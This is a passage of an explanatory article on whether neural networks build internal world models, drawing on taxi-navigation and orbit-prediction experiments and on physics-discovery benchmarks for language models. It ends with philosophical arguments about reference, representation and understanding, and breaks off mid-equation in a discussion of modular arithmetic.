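If the network fails because it loses track of the taxi's location, supplying the correct location should help. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the taxi's true intersection to the network's activations after every turn, changing nothing else.

| Test of the random-walk network | Unaided | With the true position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
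| Rides that arrive despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The detours were the harshest kind, with a 75 per cent chance of the least likely legal turn. The repair removed about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, which is strong evidence that the map was usable and that the weak point was locating the taxi on it. But the repair prevented only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Either the network had other problems besides losing track of the taxi's position, or this way of reinforcing the position was only partly effective.

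The compression test also turned out to measure mostly how well the network kept its place on a long ride, which is not what its design suggests. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, including the 94 that failed, the activations after both routes encoded the correct shared corner. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and changed only the destination, the pass rate fell from 98 per cent for the nearest destinations to 17 per cent for the farthest. A network can also pass the test while navigating badly, because its predictions after the two routes can agree and both be wrong. Early in training, the smaller network passed 40 per cent of the time, although fewer than 2 per cent of its long rides avoided illegal turns.

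### The networks that had no such map

The two networks trained on direct routes are a different matter. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to them and found very little.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
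| Next corner recovered, out of legal moves | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides that arrive despite forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The original verdict largely stands for these networks. They have a working goal compass and can find excellent routes in familiar conditions, but most of the map is missing or in a form that these methods do not detect. The shortest-path network does hold some information about position. In a separate experiment, a trained probe identified the taxi's current intersection 92 per cent of the time, in line with the 2024 result, while the method based on averages did so only 54 per cent of the time. But editing the activations along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only about a fifth of scenes, so a probe can evidently find the position without finding a code that reliably guides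 the next turn.

The difference probably comes from the routes used in training. Network size does not explain it, because the noisy-path network has the same design and number of weights as the random-walk network, and it processed nearly twice as many tokens in training. A taxi that always drives efficiently leaves no record of what happens after a wrong turn, whereas a random walk samples streets without regard to where they lead.

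Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on four-by-four grids whose squares had new names each time. The network trained on random walks built up coordinates for the squares, and from its eighth layer on it no longer needed the list of past moves. Networks trained to give shortest paths depended on that list in every layer. One of them was perfect on its own task but solved only 3.6 per cent of paths straight across a slightly larger grid. Further training with random walks as input made it more flexible but left it just as dependent on the list. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the compression test 98 per cent of the time and one trained on championship games almost never did.

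The 2024 tests ranked the networks correctly, but it was a mistake to treat every failure as a fault in the map. An illegal turn can come from a missing street, from an error about where the taxi is, or from interference by the codes for other corners, which can overwhelm a correct position signal. The route looks the same in each case. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous, since the shortest-path network found the best route 97 per cent of the time without a map that anyone could recover. The same caution applies to chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess-playing networks with programs designed to expose their errors. For most of the networks, at least one program succeeded nearly every time, and the paper concludes that their world models "are not sound". The success rate shows that the networks are unreliable in those positions, but not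 whether the fault lies in how they represent the board or in how they use that representation.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

To push a transformer to summarise the past instead of looking it up, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task. Let h_t be the network's final activations after token t. A small extra network, g, receives these activations and the next token and predicts the next activations:

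ĥ_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the real h_{t+1}, while the main network still learns to predict tokens. For the taxi, g must predict the main network's state after a turn from its previous state and the turn, without access to the rest of the route. This makes g a transition model for the main network's activations, similar in spirit to LeCun's JEPA. The extra network is not needed after training.

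Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are exact, h_t is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. This is because one can generate the whole future from h_t alone. h_t gives the probabilities for the next token, g uses that token to produce the next state, and the process repeats. A real network only approximates the theorem's conditions.

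The researchers trained small networks on the Manhattan random walks with and without the extra task, using six passes through the data instead of the original single pass. The extra task raised the share of valid routes from 97.0 to 98.7 per cent. With random detours at three quarters of the turns, it raised the share from 85 to 95 per cent, though a network trained to predict several tokens ahead did equally well on that test.

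Beckmann and colleagues later examined two of these networks, which differed mainly in how well probes could recover the streets. Probes recovered the next corner for 94.8 per cent of legal moves in the network with the extra task and 81.9 per cent in the one without it, which makes sense because predicting the next state requires knowing where a turn leads. On long rides, the network with the extra task lost its place on 0.24 per cent of steps, compared with 0.56 per cent for the other. On the harshest detours, the two performed almost equally, at 78.5 and 77.5 per cent. Both beat the original random-walk network's 63.1 per cent, perhaps partly because they were trained for longer. Yet teleportation had worked for more intersections in the original network than in either of them. Their advantage over it seems to come from using the map more reliably, since the original lost its place on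 1.52 per cent of steps.

A new training objective helps much less when networks are trained on direct routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the shortest-path data to train networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to match their own later activations. The best compression score rose only from 10.8 to 14.3 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of successful rides rose from 69 to 73 per cent.

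Zhong and colleagues also found that predicting several tokens ahead can lead a model to learn false shortcuts. They trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D that was not in the data. Matching later activations reduced this effect on larger graphs but did not remove it.

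The benefit for ordinary language is also small so far. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Predicting the next state raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to at most 59.2 per cent, and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

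## Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

The taxi networks had to handle new routes, but only on streets in their training data, and the only question was where to turn. A scientific theory should also answer questions that nobody had in mind when collecting the data. Planetary motion is the classic example. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the size of the orbit, a, fixes its period, T. With a in multiples of the Earth's orbit and T in years, the rule is

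T² = a³

Mars's orbit is 1.524 times the size of the Earth's, so its year should last about 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Isaac Newton later derived this rule from a law of gravity. His version includes M, the mass of the star in multiples of the Sun's:

T² = a³ / M

An orbit the size of the Earth's takes 0.71 years around a star twice as heavy as the Sun. Kepler's rule would give one year, because it summarises orbits around the Sun and has no term for the star's mass.

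Both rules predict the planets' periods very well. Newton's also explains them by giving the mechanism behind the orbits, and the same mechanism accounts for moons, tides and the pull on a planet at any moment. Philosophers disagree about whether having such an explanation amounts to understanding, but it clearly makes a practical difference. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's rule.

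### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a given world model should have an inductive bias towards rules that depend only on the state. By "world model" they mean a set of states and a rule that assigns one of them to each input, such as the board that results from a list of moves. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Choose the world model to test for.
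2. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state, and label about 100 inputs with the answers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat with many such tasks and compare the answers.

The probe checks whether the network's answers depend on the state, not whether each answer is right, because a few examples may fit several answers. When the answers are all 0 or 1, it gives two scores. "Respecting state" is how often the network gives the same answer for two inputs that lead to the same state, and "distinguishing state" is how often it gives different answers for two inputs that lead to different states.

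A lift starts on the ground floor. It ends on floor 1 after the moves in log A ("up") or log B ("up, up, down"), and on floor 2 after those in log C ("up, up") or log D ("up, up, up, down"). Four tasks cover every way of labelling the two floors, and a fine-tuned network answers as follows.

| Correct label for floor 1, floor 2 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
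| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In two pairs of logs, A with B and C with D, both logs end on the same floor. Over four tasks that makes eight comparisons, and the answers match in four, so the network scores 0.5 for respecting state. In the other four pairs, the logs end on different floors, which makes 16 comparisons. The answers differ in four of these, so the network scores 0.25 for distinguishing state. Its answers depend on the last entry in the log instead of the floor.

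A network that based its answers on the floor would score 1 and 0.5. The second score cannot be higher because both floors have the same label in half of the tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would respect state perfectly but never distinguish between states.

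One of their experiments closely resembled this lift. An agent moved left, moved right or stayed put on a line of up to five positions. All five kinds of network they trained made only legal moves, but on the longest line the transformer scored just 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Five samples, five laws

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems of up to ten planets each, using Newton's laws, and recorded each body's position once a week or once every six months. They converted the positions to tokens by sorting each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

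The model predicted orbits very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not been trained on. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The state of an orbit consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 artificial tasks, each a simple linear function of this state, and compared its outputs with those of a predictor that received the true state. The network often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

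They then tried a quantity that matters in physics, the force between a planet and its star:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, the network predicted forces with the wrong sizes and directions. In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions. The regression found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A separate version of the experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, produced F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

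The important result is that the search could have returned Newton's law, but the law did not fit the network's predictions. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple predictor, which looked up the two most similar known cases, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. The odd formulas are not evidence that the network was computing cosines of cosines, because a search that has to fit inaccurate predictions with sines, cosines and exponentials will return something strange.

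### Wrong boards with the right moves

The probe gave a similar result for Othello. The transformer ranked a legal move first 99.9 per cent of the time but scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A network of the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves had not increased the transformer's bias towards the board.

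Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. To check, they compared how well the networks distinguished two kinds of pairs: different boards with the same legal moves, and boards with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second, and all the other designs also scored lower on the first. The researchers also fine-tuned a network of another design, Mamba, to draw the whole board. When it drew the board wrongly, the wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, much as the Manhattan network had similar codes for corners with the same turns.

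This result is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, in which linear probes read almost every square correctly and editing the network's internal board changed the predicted moves. A network can use a board to choose moves without building on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. In the same paper, training on Othello did help the transformer with new questions about the board. After fine-tuning to identify which colour had more discs after each move, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch.

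### Knowledge that fine-tuning can erase

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. They tested both on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
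|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The force was therefore much easier to read from the activations than from the positions. Full fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This explanation fits the solar-system test well but the larger test less well, because Vafa's group describe sampling stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses for the larger test.

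The recovered law was also only approximate, because the formula fitted to the linear probe's output added an extra expression in distance and mass to the 1/r² term. And a probe cannot show whether the network uses the force to predict the next position.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. The networks predicted a simulation of supernovae badly, and linear probes could barely recover the gas's internal energy from them, with correlations of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, evidently because the networks learned the task from the labels.

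The orbit network probably held rough information about force but did not use it when fine-tuned on a few examples. The probe on unchanged activations is better evidence of what the network has learned, while the fine-tuning result matters more to someone who plans to adapt the network to a new problem with little data.

### Design choices that favour Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the design choices that kept a force law from appearing. They made three changes, using a simpler set of orbits around a single fixed star.

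The first concerned the 7,000 bins. A network starts with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins and has to learn from the data that these bins are close together. In the original network, a linear function recovered the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate map, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to work out gravity. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

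But that change let small errors build up when the network predicted from its own predictions, and planets fell into the star or flew away. The researchers then added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With both changes, it predicted more accurately than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of data.

The third change was to cut the number of past positions the network received. With two positions instead of 100, a linear probe's R² for the force rose from about 0.9 to about 0.999, while its R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse fell from about 0.998 to about 0.9. The network had learned something like Kepler's description from the long history and something like Newton's from the short one.

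The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step d,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + d² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends the path towards the star. A network given only two positions cannot measure how the path has been bending, so it has to calculate the acceleration from the planet's distance to the star, as the law of gravity does. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

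Liu and colleagues describe their changes as general ones that do not build in the physics, but the choice of two positions comes from knowing that Newton's equations need only a position and a velocity. Two positions are also enough only because every orbit in their data had the same star. The method would need adjusting for the experiment that prompted it, where the star's mass varied, because a network would need at least three positions to infer the mass from how strongly the path bends.

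The network with the long history also predicted better, since fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore favour a Keplerian model here. It is still a model, since a few numbers fix the whole ellipse and give the planet's position years ahead. It is a narrower one because those numbers can't predict the planet's path if a second star passes by. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another predictive system, which learned from positions and velocities without physical labels. Its internal frequencies varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 implied by Kepler's rule for periods.

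Building in some physics can improve prediction as well. Kepler also found that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which means the planet's angular momentum is constant. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained an orbit network to output angular momentum as a side task. Averaged over five training runs, the squared error of its 128-step forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), although the forecasts did not use the side task's predictions. Results varied a lot between runs. A control network trained to output a quantity that is not constant had a much higher average error, 2.02, but still did better than the angular-momentum network in two of the five runs.

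Predictions that followed a physical law more closely were not always more accurate. Christou and colleagues gave their most accurate network an additional training task, about how each planet's representation changes over time. Its predicted orbits then conserved angular momentum better, but its position error more than doubled.

### Language models and unfamiliar laws

Language models have an advantage over the orbit network, since Newton's law appears many times in their training text. In July 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would use the law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with a number labelled "outcome" for ten of them, and had to predict the other 440 outcomes. Each outcome was the strength of the gravitational force at that position, but the prompt left this out. Across five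 solar systems, most of the predictions were poor.

The task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. In the published example, the sun is at (0, 0), and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times, so an inverse-square law fits. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The models probably had difficulty recognising which law to apply.

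The more recent *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered physics, where recalling textbook physics is not enough. Some worlds have hidden particles or forces that change over time. A model places test particles, studies their paths, and then submits a program that predicts motion and an explanation in words. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's, but their explanations scored about the same, at 0.59 and 0.61 out of 1. To pass a world, a model had to do well on both prediction and explanation. Claude passed half of the worlds in at least one of five attempts, and GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent. When the researchers allowed more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving after the fourth round but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think that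 it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

Better prediction also did not reliably mean better explanation on real scientific data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current research. It scored each proposed formula on its fit to new data and, separately, on whether it met the problem's scientific requirements. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid in only 53.6 per cent of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that does not exist.

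The same study hid newly altered laws in simulators and graded how much of each law's structure the models recovered. A model that reproduced the published formula without the new terms scored 50 per cent. GPT-6 averaged 72 per cent, 14 points above GPT-5.5, so newer models are getting better at finding structure they cannot have memorised.

Models do much worse when nobody tells them that there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms, most with one altered law, and asked them only to explore. GPT-6-Astra discovered the law in 16.7 per cent of runs with altered physics, and the other 11 models never did. When given an explicit task and a clue, GPT-6-Astra found it in 28.6 per cent. In one room, a red ball started moving by itself after a pause. GPT-6-Astra postponed its planned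 experiment to investigate the movement and found the law, while Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

A discovery counted only if it was correct in every detail and the model's experiments supported every claim. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7 per cent of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence.

### Video and hurricanes

A 2025 study by Motamed and colleagues, cited in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026), found that video generators with very realistic output violate basic physical principles. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three systems that predict an internal state instead of pixels, using simple simulations that included a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They had each system predict its internal state over a series of actions, then compared the prediction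 with the state it computed from the real images. None of the systems modelled the motion faithfully, and predictions could be inaccurate after only a few steps even when the system did well at its task.

One cause was that the systems estimated velocity poorly from images. A small error in velocity barely changes the next frame, so it adds little to the training loss, but it grows with every further step. Christou and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network that predicted a swinging pendulum from two images. Over 20 seconds, its typical angle error was about 50 degrees. When a learned equation of motion advanced the pendulum's state instead, the error fell to about 13 degrees, although the researchers had to supply the true accelerations in training.

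Hurricane forecasting shows that prediction can be valuable without an explicit theory. Conventional weather models calculate future weather from equations for the motion of air and heat, whereas Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from data. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were about as accurate as 3.5-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' leading physics-based system. In the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

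An extra day of warning helps a town decide whether to evacuate, even if the network contains nothing like the laws of fluid motion. The town needs an accurate forecast, and the model's record on recent storms is good evidence that it will get one. That record is much weaker evidence about hurricanes in a far warmer climate, which may fall outside the cases the model has learned from, like planets around a heavier star.

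## Does having a world model amount to understanding?

People use "understanding" for several different achievements, and a predictive internal model counts differently towards each. Suppose a lift's control panel displays "Brake engaged, car held between floors". Understanding this message could mean:

- grasping what the words refer to, so that "brake" picks out brakes;
- grasping why things happen, such as why a power cut makes the brake engage;
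- being able to use the knowledge in new cases, such as a lift of another make;
- consciously comprehending it, as a trapped passenger does when the message sinks in.

A network might read the lift's event log, represent the car's position and use that representation to predict the next entry. It can probably apply what it has learned to some new logs, though only experiments can show which. Whether it understands why the brake engages depends on whether it also models causes. Whether anything inside it refers to a real lift depends partly on which theory of reference is right. Its predictions provide almost no evidence about whether it is conscious.

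### The argument from form

The best-known argument against understanding in language models is about what words refer to. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns only from form, which means the strings of text themselves.
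2. Meaning is a relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that usually concerns something outside the text.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples that show only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, with replies much like B's. When A writes about coconuts, the octopus replies sensibly, but it has never had any way of connecting that signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not understand the message even though its replies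 are fluent, so a system's fluent output can't refute their argument.

The first premise covers only systems trained solely to predict strings, which is how *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model. Developers train today's chatbots further on people's judgements of their answers, and many of these systems also process images. Bender and Koller's argument therefore applies directly to the initial training on text but not to the finished product.

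The argument depends most on the third premise. A learner can infer a lot about something hidden from the traces it leaves, as the small networks did when they tracked a machine's hidden state from its symbols. In *How important is language for human like intelligence*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue that language is an especially informative trace because it contains abstractions developed and refined over many generations. On their view, any sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language, biological or artificial, ends up with a compressed model of the world.

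This is a good reply to the claim that text contains only surface patterns, but a weaker one to doubts about reference, because a pattern of relations does not by itself determine what the related things are. A network could work out from lift logs that a hidden quantity takes two opposite values, even if nothing in the logs showed which value meant "up".

### Two theories of reference

Millière and Buckner's survey of the debate, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), shows how much the answer depends on one's theory of meaning. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to a thing through a chain of use that goes back to when someone first gave the thing that name. Someone who knows only that Craik was a psychologist, or who wrongly thinks he was a chemist, can still refer to Craik. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in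 the same way, if the model counts as a member of the community whose text it learned from.

Kripke also required that speakers intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers reply that the model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough for reference. If Pepp is right, a system could refer to coconuts without having a model of them, so finding a world model would not settle whether the system refers.

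Another theory holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though it refers to nothing that exists. A language model could learn these roles because text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts relate. On this theory, an internal model of those relations would count directly toward understanding. But the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory also required links to perception and action. Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether the correlations a network learns are real inferential roles or only resemble them.

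### When a correspondence counts as a representation

Whether anything inside the network represents the world is a separate question from what its words mean. On one view, a structure inside a system represents a structure outside it when their parts are related in matching ways. In a rat's brain, for example, place cells for neighbouring spots are more strongly connected. But matching structures are very common, so a match alone is not enough. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a frog would not represent asteroids in a remote galaxy even if the distances between patterns of activity in its brain happened to match the distances between the asteroids.

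The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore adds the condition that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two questions. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relations. Shea gives the example of neurons, which vary slightly in colour. Their hues might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. Mallory makes the related point in *Representation in LLMs* that one can keep adding dimensions along which a medium varies without adding any operation that exploits them. The second question is whether the system succeeds at its task because the internal structure matches the external one.

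A tree's rings are narrow for dry years and wide for wet ones, so a scientist can use them to reconstruct the past climate. The rings carry this information without representing anything for the tree, because the tree does not use them to regulate its growth.

A paper map in a locked drawer also matches the streets, as its maker intended, but it isn't a representation for any system in Shea's sense, because nothing is using the match. It becomes one for a walker who follows it, because whether the walker arrives depends on the map's accuracy. In everyday speech, the map represents the town even when nobody looks at it.

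A working navigation system meets both parts of Shea's condition. If someone deletes a bridge from its data, it plans routes that avoid the bridge. If someone adds a bridge that doesn't exist, its routes over that bridge fail. Its success depends on how well its stored roads match the real ones. Yet few people would say that it understands the city. It can only answer questions about how to get somewhere, and can't explain why a street is one-way. Meeting the condition makes something a representation, which is less than most people mean by understanding.

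### Do language models meet the condition?

Williams considers models whose inputs and outputs are only text. Researchers have found many correspondences between these models' activations and the world. In 2021, for example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the names of similar colours produce similar activations in a model, though the match was modest. But as with places and dates, the way people use the words has a structure similar to that of the things they name. A network might be using that structure instead, in which case its match with the colours themselves would be a side effect.

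Some evidence suggests that processing is sensitive to relations between activations. Jack Merullo and colleagues studied how language models name the capital of a country. At certain layers, the models added a list of numbers to their activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the models processed other countries, "China" moved towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though in 37 per cent of cases the addition had no effect.

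It is harder to establish whether a model's success depends on its representation matching the world, because the answer depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news has barely spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital.

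Williams identifies a model's task by looking at what training rewarded. Similarly, a frog's tongue is for catching flies rather than black specks because catching flies kept frogs alive. Initial training rewards probable text, even when the text is false. Later training on human ratings rewards answers partly because they are true or helpful. On this view, models with this further training have tasks that concern the world, even though their only contact with it may be through text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. They argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on whether training selected internal states for that purpose.

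A model trained only to predict text could still represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams proposes an experiment to test this by separating facts from word patterns. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital. Researchers could shift a model's activations to match the true capitals more closely, then shift them to match the common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Performance should be measured by the probability the model assigns to the text if it was trained only on prediction, and by the truth of its answers if it was trained on human ratings.

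Nobody had run this full comparison when Williams wrote. In the nearest experiment, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed activations away from a city's true coordinates, which made two models worse at naming its country. Pushing activations towards the true coordinates improved the answers by a much smaller amount. The researchers did not test word patterns as a rival explanation, and they scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only from text. Williams concludes that it is a "live empirical possibility" that text-only models represent the world.

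The case is stronger for the Manhattan taxi network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it meets both the structural and exploitation conditions, because its internal map matches the streets and editing its position code redirects the taxi. Reinforcing the true position also increased the number of legal rides, which is close to the evidence about success that Williams asks for. However, the network's world consists only of corners, streets and turns.

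A representation must also be able to be wrong. If a frog's neuron responds to both flies and bees, researchers need a reason to say that it means "fly" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "fly or bee" and always right. Once a theory provides that reason, they can check for such errors. Millière and Buckner describe a model that wrongly uses a plural verb with a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations, and changing only that encoded value to "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject.

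### Models that explain

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests that human understanding depends on a more demanding kind of world model, one that is compressed, captures causes, and can be run as a simulation. Without such a model, a system can predict well for the wrong reasons. For example, a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant did well on photographs like those in its training data. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions.

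Mitchell adopts a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks models by the questions they can help answer, with the solar system as the example.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question stored in it | Any other question |
| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury be tomorrow, relative to the Earth? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets | Where will Mercury be tomorrow, relative to the Earth? | How would the Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier? |
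| Simulator that includes gravity | How would the Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier? | Questions about anything its equations leave out |

The orbit experiment tested for the difference between the last two rows.

Mitchell compared the geographical layouts found in language models to maps, and their ability to follow a story to an orrery, but knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation inside the models. Some language models now simulate software environments, but producing the right next state does not show how they produce it.

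Maps and orreries also need someone to read them, and Mitchell says it is poorly understood what plays the part of that reader inside a brain or a machine. Shea's condition offers a partial answer, which is that no inner reader is needed because later processing uses the structure when the system's success depends on it. But this use can be very simple. Millière and Buckner note that the Othello network's representation of the board guides its next move, which satisfies a minimal definition of a world model. They distinguish this from running a model "offline" to try out possible futures or work out unobserved causes, and they know of no evidence that the Othello network does so.

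### Understanding by degrees

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from a view many philosophers hold, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then ask what kinds of connection researchers have found inside networks, and distinguish three levels.

A network can link different appearances of the same thing to one concept. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected the model's output as well as responding to its input.

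At the next level, a network connects concepts into facts. Some of these connections are fixed in the weights, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Others change with the input, as in Beckmann and Queloz's example of the Othello network's board.

At the highest level, which they call principled understanding, a network replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them. Their main example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained in 2023 to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn and 13 more. The training data included only some of the possible sums, and at first the network memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the sums left out of training rose to nearly 100 per cent.

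The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score that is roughly the sum, over five whole numbers k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

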